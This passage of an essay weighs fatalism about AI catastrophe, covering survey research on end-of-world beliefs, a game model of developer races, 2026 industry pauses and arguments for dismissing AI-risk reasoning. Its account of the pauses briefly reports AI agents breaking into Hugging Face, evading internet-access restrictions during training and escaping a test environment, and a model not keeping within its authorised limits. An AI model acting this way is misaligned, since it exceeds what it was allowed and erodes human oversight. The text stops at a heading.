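*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) found that people who expect the world to end soon are not among the most passive, which is evidence against the idea that expecting catastrophe makes people passive. The research covered more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Most of the results come from the main survey of 1,409 Americans, which included Catholics, two groups of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

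*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of the Americans surveyed thought the world would end in their lifetime, and that this belief generally became less common with age. Part of that decline may have nothing to do with attitudes, because younger people have more years left to live. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old both expect the world to end in 2070, only the 25-year-old is likely to say it will happen in her lifetime. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet.

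Billet and colleagues measured five features of these beliefs. They then assigned each person at random to answer questions about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* and Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describe the main results:

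| Belief about the end of the world | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is close | They saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | They saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | They gave less support to extreme action |
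| I have some control over it | They gave more support to extreme action |
| It will turn out to be a good thing | They tolerated more risk, but also gave more support to extreme action |

None of the five is quite the belief that the end is inevitable. Someone can think the end is close because people are behaving recklessly and still think people could stop, as Una does about her dam. The belief in a divine cause comes nearest to fatalism, and it went with less support for action. So did the belief that one has no personal control, which resembles Vera's. The survey therefore suggests that expecting a catastrophe doesn't make people give up, but that thinking it is beyond human control might.

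The survey can't establish that believing the end is inevitable leads people to oppose emergency measures, because Billet and colleagues assigned the risks at random but not the beliefs. People who expect God to end the world differ from others in many ways. The links between their beliefs and their answers remained when the researchers allowed for several of these differences, including political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. But a believer might oppose emergency measures because she thinks God will end the world in some other way, so that climate change or AI can't, rather than because she thinks such a disaster can't be prevented.

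The measure of extreme action is also odd. According to Felton, it consisted of spending 10% of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. Someone could be very keen to prevent nuclear war but see no use in a revolution. The result in the last row of the table, which puzzled the researchers, may be partly because people who look forward to the end of the world as we know it are more willing than most to overthrow the government.

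StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that these beliefs explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, leaving most of it unexplained.

### Fatalism and gloom about the climate

Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, used two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries to compare people who thought climate change was unstoppable with people who didn't. Those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem.

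We would expect this if fatalism makes people passive, but also if Leibniz was right that people use fatalism as an excuse. Someone who doesn't want to pay more for petrol may find it comforting to think that paying more wouldn't help. Stoetzer and Zimmermann found no sign that people changed their climate beliefs to excuse a selfish act, but they asked about the cause of global warming, not whether anyone can stop it. People who would be embarrassed to deny the science may find it more respectable to say that it's too late.

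"Unstoppable" could also express any of the three beliefs about the dam. Some people may have meant that warming would continue even if all emissions stopped tomorrow, and others may have meant that governments will never agree to stop them.

An experiment can rule out the possibility that people adopted the belief as an excuse, because the researchers decide at random who hears what. The largest relevant experiment, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants from 63 countries. Some got a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, while a comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

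Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about cutting emissions. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, which was to search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. One tree was planted for each page they completed, up to eight.

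The gloomy message made people 12.1% more willing to share the information, by far the largest effect that any of the 11 interventions had on any outcome. But people who got it planted fewer trees, and it reduced support for climate policies among those with little or moderate belief in climate change.

The message may have reduced tree planting by making the problem look so large that planting a few trees seemed pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention this possibility, but their other results make it less convincing. Two interventions that were more hopeful also reduced tree planting. In one, people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future about what they were doing for the climate. In the other, a message invited them to join in and work together. The interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so people may have been tired of the survey by the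 time they reached the number task. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the time people had spent, so fatigue may not fully explain the drop in planting.

Another of the 11 interventions was meant to convince people that collective action works. It raised support for climate policy among those who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but it didn't increase tree planting. This is only weak evidence against the idea that hopelessness was holding people back, because about half of all participants completed all eight pages and couldn't have planted any more trees.

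The experiment gives good evidence that a gloomy message can increase one response and reduce another. It gives much weaker evidence about the effect of believing that the outcome is inevitable, because the message described how bad the consequences would be, and someone can think them terrible but still avoidable. To test fatalism, researchers would need to compare two messages that describe equally severe damage, only one of which says people can no longer prevent it.

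### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

People who think advanced AI is inevitable usually give competition as the reason. They argue that if one company or country holds back, a rival will go ahead. An engineer can reason the same way about her own job, since her employer would replace her if she resigned.

This is Una's kind of belief, although people often express it as fatalism. Those who hold it accept that nobody would have advanced AI if everyone held back, but they expect that some won't. Every company can be right that its own restraint would change little and still be wrong to conclude that nothing would make a difference. Similarly, when everyone at a football match is standing, a spectator who sits down only loses his view, but if everyone sat, they could all see just as well.

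The claim also leaves out when AI will arrive and who will build it. If a company holds back and a rival builds it two years later than the company would have, the extra time may greatly help people trying to make such systems safe. Some developers reply that they should stay in front because they are more careful than whoever would replace them. That may be true, but they also have to consider how much competing with them speeds up their rivals.

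A small example shows how the belief can affect the outcome. Suppose only five developers can build a dangerous system, and each loses 1 point by holding back. If all five hold back, each gains 10 points, but if even one goes ahead, nobody gains anything and those who held back still lose their point.

If one of the developers thinks each of the other four will independently hold back with probability *p*, the probability that all four do so is *p*⁴, and holding back is worth 10*p*⁴ − 1 to her on average. This is above zero only if *p*⁴ is more than 0.1, so *p* must be more than about 56%.

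| Chance that each of the others holds back | Chance that all four do | Average result of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | −0.74 |
| 50% | 6% | −0.38 |
| 56% | 10% | About 0 |
| 70% | 24% | +1.40 |
| 90% | 66% | +5.56 |

If all five developers think the others are 50% likely to hold back, none of them will. When they see that everyone went ahead, they will conclude that they were right to expect a race. If they had all put the chance at 70%, they would all have held back, ended up 9 better off and concluded that their trust was justified. The costs and the danger are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because of what the developers believe about each other.

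So someone who tells the developers that the race is inevitable may help cause it. If she is respected enough to lower their estimates from 60% to 50%, five developers who would have held back will race instead.

The developers don't need to be very confident in each other. At the threshold, each thinks there is only a 10% chance that all the others will hold back, but the benefit is large enough to make holding back worthwhile. The threshold falls if their decisions tend to match. If the other four always decided the same way, for instance because they all responded to the same alarming incident, holding back would be worthwhile as long as they were more than 10% likely to do it.

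### How real races differ

The most obvious objection is that there are more than five developers. With 20, each would have to think every other developer about 89% likely to hold back. The number of developers also tends to grow, because ideas spread and computers become cheaper, so more companies can eventually do what only the leaders can do now.

Developers may also work in secret. After 1975 the Soviet Union ran a very large programme to develop biological weapons while it was party to a treaty that banned them. Training the most powerful AI models currently takes big data centres, which are hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what the computers inside them are doing.

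A more serious problem is that the example gives nobody a reason to cheat. A developer who goes ahead while the other four hold back gets nothing, when in reality it might win an enormous market. Suppose it would get 12, compared with 9 for holding back with the others. Each developer then does better by going ahead even if it is certain that the others won't, so trust is no longer enough. A government could restore the reason to hold back by fining anyone who goes ahead more than 3, but only if it could catch them, which is why secrecy matters most here.

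Restraint is also easier in practice than in the example, which assumes that four developers who hold back achieve nothing if the fifth goes ahead. If most of the leading companies slowed down, the rest might have fewer ideas to copy and less reason to hurry. A partial slowdown would then achieve something, so each developer could hold back with less confidence that all the others would.

The example shows that "everyone is racing" is weak evidence that everyone wants to race, because a group of developers who would all prefer to stop can look exactly like a group who wouldn't. It can't show whether a race will stop.

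### The pauses of 2026

No AI company joined the pause proposed in 2023, but several stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

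On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote "Dario is right". Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused most work that lets its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

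These events are evidence against outright fatalism. Companies with a great deal of money at stake stopped training runs and delayed a release, so people evidently can stop. The essay and the replies to it also suggest that at least some people in the race would prefer it to be slower. In the example of the five developers, hearing rivals say this should raise each developer's estimate of the chance that the others will hold back.

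These pauses are weaker evidence that the industry will slow down together. OpenAI paused after its own agents had misbehaved, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. One would expect short pauses like this whether or not the companies could ever agree on a slower pace, so they are little evidence either way. A company staying paused while its rivals overtook it would be stronger evidence. OpenAI's shelved release comes closest, since Google announced a new model two days after Reuters reported it. But OpenAI had its own reasons not to sell a model that didn't reliably keep within its limits.

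The public promises were also narrower than the calls to slow down. Of Amodei's three proposals, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Neither promised to slow down alone. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Each company seems willing to hold back only if the others do, which is how the five developers behave when they don't trust each other enough. Outside evaluators could help because they would make it harder to work in secret. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, suggested that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

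The American government could fine companies that go ahead and inspect those that claim to have stopped, which the companies can't do themselves, but it declined. CBS News quoted President Trump as saying in late September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company gains by going ahead alone, as it probably does, the government's refusal is stronger evidence for Una's pessimism than the pauses are against it.

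The refusal is also a choice. Four days before the signing, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. Talks are easy to hold and may lead nowhere. But people often argue that America shouldn't slow down because "China will build it anyway," and some people in China presumably say the same about America. If each government is waiting for the other, a credible offer from either could change what both do.

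## When is it reasonable to reject an argument one cannot fault?

A person may be unable to answer the argument that AI could bring catastrophe and still not believe it. People respond to trick proofs in a similar way, though with AI the response can look like denial. Anyone who knows some algebra can write a proof that 1 equals 0 in which every line looks right. A reader who can't find the mistake, usually a hidden division by zero, correctly concludes that there must be one and doesn't doubt arithmetic. Whether she can reasonably treat the four-step argument about AI the same way depends on how well she can judge such arguments and how good her reasons are for thinking the conclusion false.

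### Arguments that convince too easily

Scott Alexander, who worries about AI himself, gives some of the best reasons for resisting an argument one cannot fault. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other crackpots. They were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but one explained Noah's flood by the fall of Atlantis and another by a change in the Earth's orbit, and they couldn't all be right. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors of archaeology, even when an argument against them made complete sense to him.

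Alexander uses Bayes' rule to defend rejecting arguments he cannot fault. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep the probability he started with.

Most people have some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 dramatic claims are true, and that advocates can make 90% of the true ones compelling. The probability that a compelling claim is true then depends on how many of the 95 false ones would also convince the listener.

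| Share of false claims that convince her | True claims she finds compelling | False claims she finds compelling | Chance that a compelling claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% |
| 40% | 4.5 | 38 | 11% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

The listener in the middle row should roughly double her probability for the conclusion when she hears a compelling argument, but still consider it very unlikely. She cannot easily tell which row she is in, because a false argument that fools her feels the same as a true one. She can test herself with mutually incompatible theories, like those of Alexander's crackpots. If three of them have each convinced her, she has been convinced by at least two false theories.

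Alexander thinks that refusing to accept arguments they cannot fault protects people from swindlers and fanatics, who can often out-argue them. But someone who rejects every compelling claim will also reject the true ones. He is glad that some people are willing to be persuaded, because only they can discover that a basic belief everyone shares is wrong.

Alexander uses the policy mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He evidently doesn't count AI among them, since he puts the chance of extinction at 20%. A listener who applied the policy to AI would still need something to believe instead. On ancient history she can follow the professors, but AI researchers disagree about extinction, and their median estimate in 2023 was 5%. If she adopts that estimate, she will be less worried than Alexander but will still think the danger is real.

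### Moore's reply

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a different reason for rejecting an argument without finding its flaw. Bertrand Russell had argued that Moore couldn't know for certain that he was looking at a pencil. Moore replied that Russell's view rested on four assumptions, and that he was more certain of the pencil than of any of them (quoted in part in lecture slides from the University of Hong Kong). *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (Kelly 2005) examines David Lewis's term for such a belief, a "Moorean fact", which is something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

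It can be reasonable to reject the conclusion of an argument one cannot fault, because the argument shows only that some of one's beliefs are inconsistent, not which of them to change. Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, but agrees that each of four events that would together amount to one is 80% likely, given the earlier ones. The probability of all four is then about 41%, so she has to change something. She could raise her 1% estimate, or keep it and lower the others, for example by cutting one of them from 80% to 2%. She should change whichever belief she had less reason to hold.

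Moore had excellent reason to keep believing the pencil existed, because he could see it. Nobody has seen what happens after people build machines that outdo them at nearly all important work. A listener who is sure it will turn out well must be relying on something else, such as the failure of earlier predictions or the opinions of good forecasters, and she can't reasonably be more certain than that evidence allows.

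Philosophers doubt this reply even when it is used to defend the belief that a pencil exists. Notes from the University of Hong Kong point out that it doesn't explain what is wrong with the sceptic's argument, and *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes the idea that common sense is more plausible than philosophical claims. In *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, McPherson mentions the complaint that arguments like Moore's beg the question. He also notes that some philosophers think these arguments work only as defence, helping to justify Moore's own belief but giving his opponent no reason to change hers. The same is true in conversations about AI. It may be perfectly reasonable to think "I'm surer that we'll be fine than that you're right about all this", but saying so doesn't rebut the argument unless the speaker explains why she is so sure.

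### Fantl's defence of the closed mind

Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), goes further than either Alexander or Moore. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" to someone who has spent significant time on it, finds each step compelling and can't expose a flaw. On his account, she is open-minded towards the argument only if she is willing to become less confident of her own view when that happens. He argues that often she shouldn't be:

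1. People can often know that an argument against their view is misleading, even when it is apparently flawless to them.
2. Someone who knows that an argument is misleading shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly, because that means being willing to move towards a conclusion she knows is false.
3. In many ordinary situations she shouldn't engage with it closed-mindedly either, because she would have to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective.

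So people often shouldn't engage with arguments against what they know.

Fantl defends premise 1 by arguing that unsurprising evidence is weak evidence. Gregory Stoutenburg, who reviewed the book for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, gives the example of a fair coin, which will quite often land heads twice in a row, so two heads are weak evidence that a coin is biased. Similarly, it isn't surprising if an amateur can't fault a misleading argument that uses methods she doesn't understand. Fantl's examples include statistical analyses of controlled experiments that seem to show psychic powers. A statistician learns something from failing to find the mistake in one, but someone who has never studied statistics learns very little. Fantl thinks she can still know that psychic powers don't exist, partly because it seems obvious to her, and what seems obvious may draw on a lifetime of experience.

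The reviewer of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* agrees that people can sometimes keep their knowledge when they can't fault an argument against it, but thinks Fantl has the wrong explanation. A reader who can't fault the logician Graham Priest's argument that some contradictions are true can still reject it, because she has reason to think that most expert logicians do find it flawed. If she had no idea what they thought, her sense that contradictions are obviously false wouldn't be enough. The reviewer also imagines an expert and a novice who know the same thing and then meet an argument against it that neither can fault. Fantl's view has the seemingly absurd result that the expert may have to give up her knowledge while the novice keeps hers, even though the novice can see that the expert has changed her mind.

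The reviewer also worries that Fantl's advice encourages "ostrich epistemology". Fantl grants that a person would no longer know that George Washington was the first American president if she heard many historians deny it on television. But if she knows it before the programme starts, and knows that anything said against it must be misleading, his principles seem to imply that she should change the channel.

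Fantl responds to the risk of abuse by saying that advice can be correct even if people find it hard to follow. His advice is for people who know they are right, and someone who only thinks she knows has misapplied it. Stoutenburg thinks Fantl's conclusions follow if people know as many controversial things as Fantl says, and that anyone who dislikes those conclusions should question whether people know so much. Miriam Schleifer McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, says that when harmful false beliefs are spreading, people have good reason to engage with at least some of those who hold them.

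Even if Fantl is right, his argument does little to justify dismissing the case for danger from AI. It applies to what a person already knows, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that no catastrophe will happen. For the same reason, someone who expects catastrophe can't use it to ignore the sceptics.

### Cegłowski's view from outside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski drew on Alexander's essay in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk against worrying about AI. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended it. Cegłowski had learned how persuadable he was while driving home through Vermont late at night, listening to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists. He sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

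He asks his audience to imagine people in funny robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years. Someone taking the inside view examines their arguments and may be utterly persuaded after an hour. Someone taking the outside view notices that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult, however good their arguments are.

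Cegłowski argues against the idea of superintelligence from both the inside and outside views. His inside arguments are rebuttals. For example, he says that Stephen Hawking was brilliant but couldn't talk a cat into a cat carrier, so a brilliant machine might not be able to control people. His outside arguments concern what the belief resembles and how it affects the people who hold it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered both kinds in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

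| Cegłowski's outside argument | MIRI's reply |
|---|---|
| The belief is a religion, with a god that people build themselves and several routes to immortality. | Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and only arguments and results can tell them apart. |
| It brings other strange beliefs with it, such as that people will upload their minds and settle the galaxy. | People can accept one without the others, and it would be odd if such a big change had no extreme effects. |
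| Nobody can test it by experiment. | This is a huge problem, but where a failed test could be fatal, people have to rely more on argument. |
| Believers start to manipulate people and seek power. | Nobody should set the budget for nuclear safety by the temperament of the physicist Leó Szilárd. |

MIRI's general objection is that people can use outside arguments just as easily against unusual views that are correct. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that his work would save a billion lives, a critic could have replied that hardly anyone in history had done such a thing. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost.

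This is true, but a person who bet against *everyone* who claimed to be able to fly would have won nearly every time. Whether that is a good policy depends on how bad the one loss would be. MIRI itself makes the similar point that missing every "first" is acceptable when people can cheaply run an experiment to find out, but not when they can't.

MIRI also says that once you have heard someone's arguments, it hardly matters whether he looks like a crank. That would be right if bad arguments never fooled the listener. Suppose that 60% of people who make false claims look like cranks, but only 20% of those who make true ones do, and that looking like a crank is unrelated to how persuasive they are. If the speaker looks like a crank, the listener who is convinced by 40% of false claims should lower her estimate that the claim is true from 11% to 4%. Even the listener who is convinced by only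 5% should lower hers from 49% to 24%. The outside view is useful to both, but the poorer judge needs it more because she has little else to go on.

The conclusion that the outside view supports can change, though. MIRI's reply listed ten researchers, including Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, as evidence that concern about AI looked respectable even from outside. Cegłowski was also speaking of the technology of 2016 when he said that AI risk was inaccessible to experiment. Since then, AI agents have broken out of a closed test environment, which is some empirical evidence about step 3.

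### Long arguments

Cegłowski distrusts people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning", and the arithmetic is partly on his side. The table puts a probability on each of the four steps, assuming that the earlier ones have come true. (To do this, step 4 has to say that failures *do* remove human control, rather than that they could.)

| Step | Each lower by 0.1 | Starting estimate | Each higher by 0.1 |
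|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build AI that outdoes them at nearly all important work | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2. Competition leads them to build it and give it wide powers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3. They fail to make it pursue what they intend | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4. The failures remove human control for good | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All four | 5% | 11% | 22% |

In the middle column, no step looks far-fetched, but the whole chain has only an 11% chance. A listener who accepts the conclusion because each step seems plausible has not multiplied the probabilities. The other columns show how imprecise the 11% is. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 0.5 rather than 0.6 for step 3, but changes that small, all in the same direction, are enough to halve or double the result. Making the danger negligible takes much larger changes. To get down to 1%, the listener would have to lower the probability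 of every step by about 0.25.

The same is true of Joseph Carlsmith's longer argument. He gave its six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Lowering each by ten points gives about 2%, and raising each by ten points (stopping at 100%) gives about 13%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an outcome look very unlikely by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities together. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One such result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen, but there are good reasons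 to suspect the method.

People are reluctant to call anything 95% likely, and the effect of their caution compounds over many stages. Six stages at 95% each give a combined probability of 74%, while six at 90% give only 53%. People may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. And they tend to judge the later stages by how things look today, rather than how they would look if the earlier stages had already happened. A candidate who has won several primaries is stronger than he seemed the summer before, so his chance of surviving the next stage should go up.

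With AI, that last mistake can make the answer too low or too high. If companies have tried hard to make their systems do what they intend and failed, the problem must be harder than it looked, so the figure for step 4 may need to be higher than 0.4. But if companies have given AI wide powers, they may have done so because it passed years of tests, in which case the figure for step 3 may need to be lower than 0.5.

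Splitting can also make catastrophe look likely, if a forecaster splits up safety instead. She might say that researchers must find a method of controlling advanced AI, companies must adopt that method, governments must stop any company that won't, and all this must happen before the first serious failure. If she gives each condition a 70% chance, the probability of safety is 24% and the probability of catastrophe is 76%. She has made the same mistakes as before. Governments may not need to stop anyone, for example, or the first serious failure may be small enough to learn from. If she gets 11% by splitting up catastrophe and 76% by splitting up safety, she should conclude that her numbers depend more on how she drew up the list than on what she knows about AI.

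### Failed predictions of doom

Many people who can't fault the argument point out that others have predicted doom before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists popular fears about nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and observes that civilisation has survived. It traces the pattern back to the end of the First World War, when writers across the West suddenly began to worry that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Even the Industrial Revolution had produced no such popular fear. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice.

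The writers of the 1920s and 1930s were right that weapons would become far more destructive, and some of them foresaw the bombing of cities. They also thought civilisation wouldn't survive it, and so far they have been wrong. This is a useful precedent for a sceptic about AI, because it shows that people can correctly predict how a technology will develop and still be mistaken about the final outcome.

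Past predictions of technological doom are good evidence that such predictions can become popular whether or not they are true, but they are weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is. Some could still come true, such as those of nuclear war. Others were warnings about what would happen if nobody acted, and sometimes people did act. The mass famines that people expected in the 1960s didn't come, partly because plant breeders such as Borlaug had developed much higher-yielding wheat.

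How much the record should reassure people also depends on which earlier cases they compare AI with, which statisticians call choosing a reference class. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if none of *n* predictions has come true, the next has a chance of 1 in *n* + 2, so the choice of which predictions to count can change the estimate greatly.

| What she counts | Failures so far | Chance that the next one comes true |
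|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world of every kind, including religious ones | 200, say | 0.5% |
| Popular predictions that technology would destroy civilisation | 5 | 14% |
| Predictions about machines that outdo people at nearly all important work, once such machines exist | 0 | 50% |

None of these figures is a sensible estimate of the danger from AI, because the rule assumes that a prediction has an even chance of coming true before there is any record, which is far too high. But the figures vary a hundredfold depending on which predictions one counts, so one can conclude very little from "these predictions always fail" until the person saying it specifies which predictions she means. The best way to choose is to ask why the earlier ones failed. If they failed because people had time to notice the trouble and adapt, she needs to work out whether people would have time with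 AI, and that means going back to the steps of the argument.

Nobody could ever see a prediction of human extinction come true. If 1,000 planets like ours each faced five dangers, and each danger had a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 951 planets would survive all five. If each danger had a 50% chance, about 31 would. People on every surviving planet could look back on five failed predictions of extinction and feel reassured, but their record would be the same in both cases.

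An astronomer who picked a planet at random and found people alive there would have good evidence that the dangers were small. Philosophers disagree about whether the inhabitants can reason the same way, since they could never have found themselves extinct. This problem only arises with extinction or something close to it. People would have noticed if a famine or a war had killed half of humanity, so the record is evidence that predictions of lesser disasters tend to be wrong. Even for extinction, the problem only makes the record less reassuring and doesn't add a reason to expect extinction.

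### Acting on an argument one doubts

Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who were preparing to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. Someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists didn't have to believe that it would in order to do the calculations, and they decided that there was a satisfactory margin of safety.

A listener who rejects the argument about AI is in a similar position. In the example of the 100 dramatic claims, she rightly thinks that a compelling claim is probably false, but it still has an 11% chance of being true. Even if she ignores the argument, her initial estimate was 5%, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. A 1% risk would still mean 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Reducing that risk to 0.9% would save eight million lives on average.

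Even so, she doesn't have to support every proposed remedy. The burden of testing AI systems before release is small compared with what is at stake. Halting AI research for decades might do great harm if it delayed cures for common diseases, and someone who puts the danger at 1% could reasonably favour the tests and oppose the halt. But she would have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each, because "I don't believe it" isn't enough to reject either.

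This kind of reasoning seems to justify almost anything if carried far enough. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for $5 and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill a hundred billion billion people in another universe. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, multiplying that chance by the number of people gives 100 million expected deaths, so it seems that you should pay. If you still refuse, he can increase the number of people he threatens to kill.

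Hardly anyone thinks you should pay the mugger, but it is hard to say why you shouldn't. You might argue that the more people he claims he can kill, the less likely it is that he can do it, so claiming a bigger number doesn't strengthen his case. You might argue that paying him is just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Or you might ignore all chances below some threshold, though it is hard to say where the threshold should be, and many tiny risks can add up to a large one. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging, and has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

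Cegłowski thinks people who worry about AI typically argue from "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities." He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined so many future lives that, if the happiness of each were a single teardrop, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. By this reasoning, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of making a difference would outweigh malaria and war, and it would be irrational to work on anything else. Cegłowski heard a similar argument growing up under communism, where the need to fix the world first was supposed to explain why everything was always broken.

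Only some arguments about AI are open to this objection. One way to tell which is to count only the people alive today. For someone who puts the danger at 1%, the case for taking it seriously is still strong. A 1% chance isn't tiny like the mugger's, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely. For someone who really believes the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life, and she would have reason to act only if she counted an astronomical number of future people. She can refuse for the same reasons that she refuses the mugger, but she would need very good evidence to be that sure.

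## Do a speaker's interests count against what the speaker says?

A listener who can't judge the argument about AI may try to judge the speaker instead. People on both sides encourage this by attributing the other side's views to its motives.

| Motive | What people say about sceptics | What people say about those who warn |
|---|---|---|
| Money | They work for AI companies or own shares in them | They are selling AI, or need donations from frightened people |
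| Standing | They have spent their careers building this technology | They have spent their careers predicting disaster |
| Friends | Their colleagues would laugh at them for worrying | Their friends would drop them for not worrying |
| Feelings | They couldn't sleep if they believed it | It makes their lives feel important |

All eight entries are probably true of somebody. They bear on the chance of a catastrophe when the speaker has only said what she believes, because her motives affect how far her word can be trusted. If she has set out an argument, the listener can examine it without knowing anything about her.

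### Bulverism and the genetic fallacy

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to make the mistake. Lewis thought that people of his time did this instead of answering their opponents. Worldview Bulletin quotes his story about the habit's imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

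His mother may even have been right about why her husband was lecturing the family on triangles. That makes no difference to the triangles.

Lewis also imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check his arithmetic rather than study his wishes. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may explain why. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis insists on demonstrating an error before looking for its causes.

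Bulverism is close to the genetic fallacy, since both judge a belief by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure when he dozed off and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was not a good reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists have since found strong evidence that it is.

The origin of a belief can still matter, because learning about it can take away a reason for the belief. If a woman discovers that her watch stopped yesterday, she can no longer rely on it when it shows three o'clock. She shouldn't conclude that it isn't three, but should go back to whatever she would have thought without the watch. Likewise, even if Kaplan is right that fears of AI come from films, that doesn't show that AI is safe.

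According to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis held that all beliefs have causes and that reasons are a special kind of cause. A Bulverist tries to show that his opponent has only ordinary causes for his belief, while he has reasons. Most people have both. An engineer may doubt that AI is dangerous both because she owns shares in an AI company and because she has spent ten years watching such systems fail at simple tasks. Pointing out that she owns shares doesn't address the evidence from her experience.

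### Warnings that pay and warnings that cost

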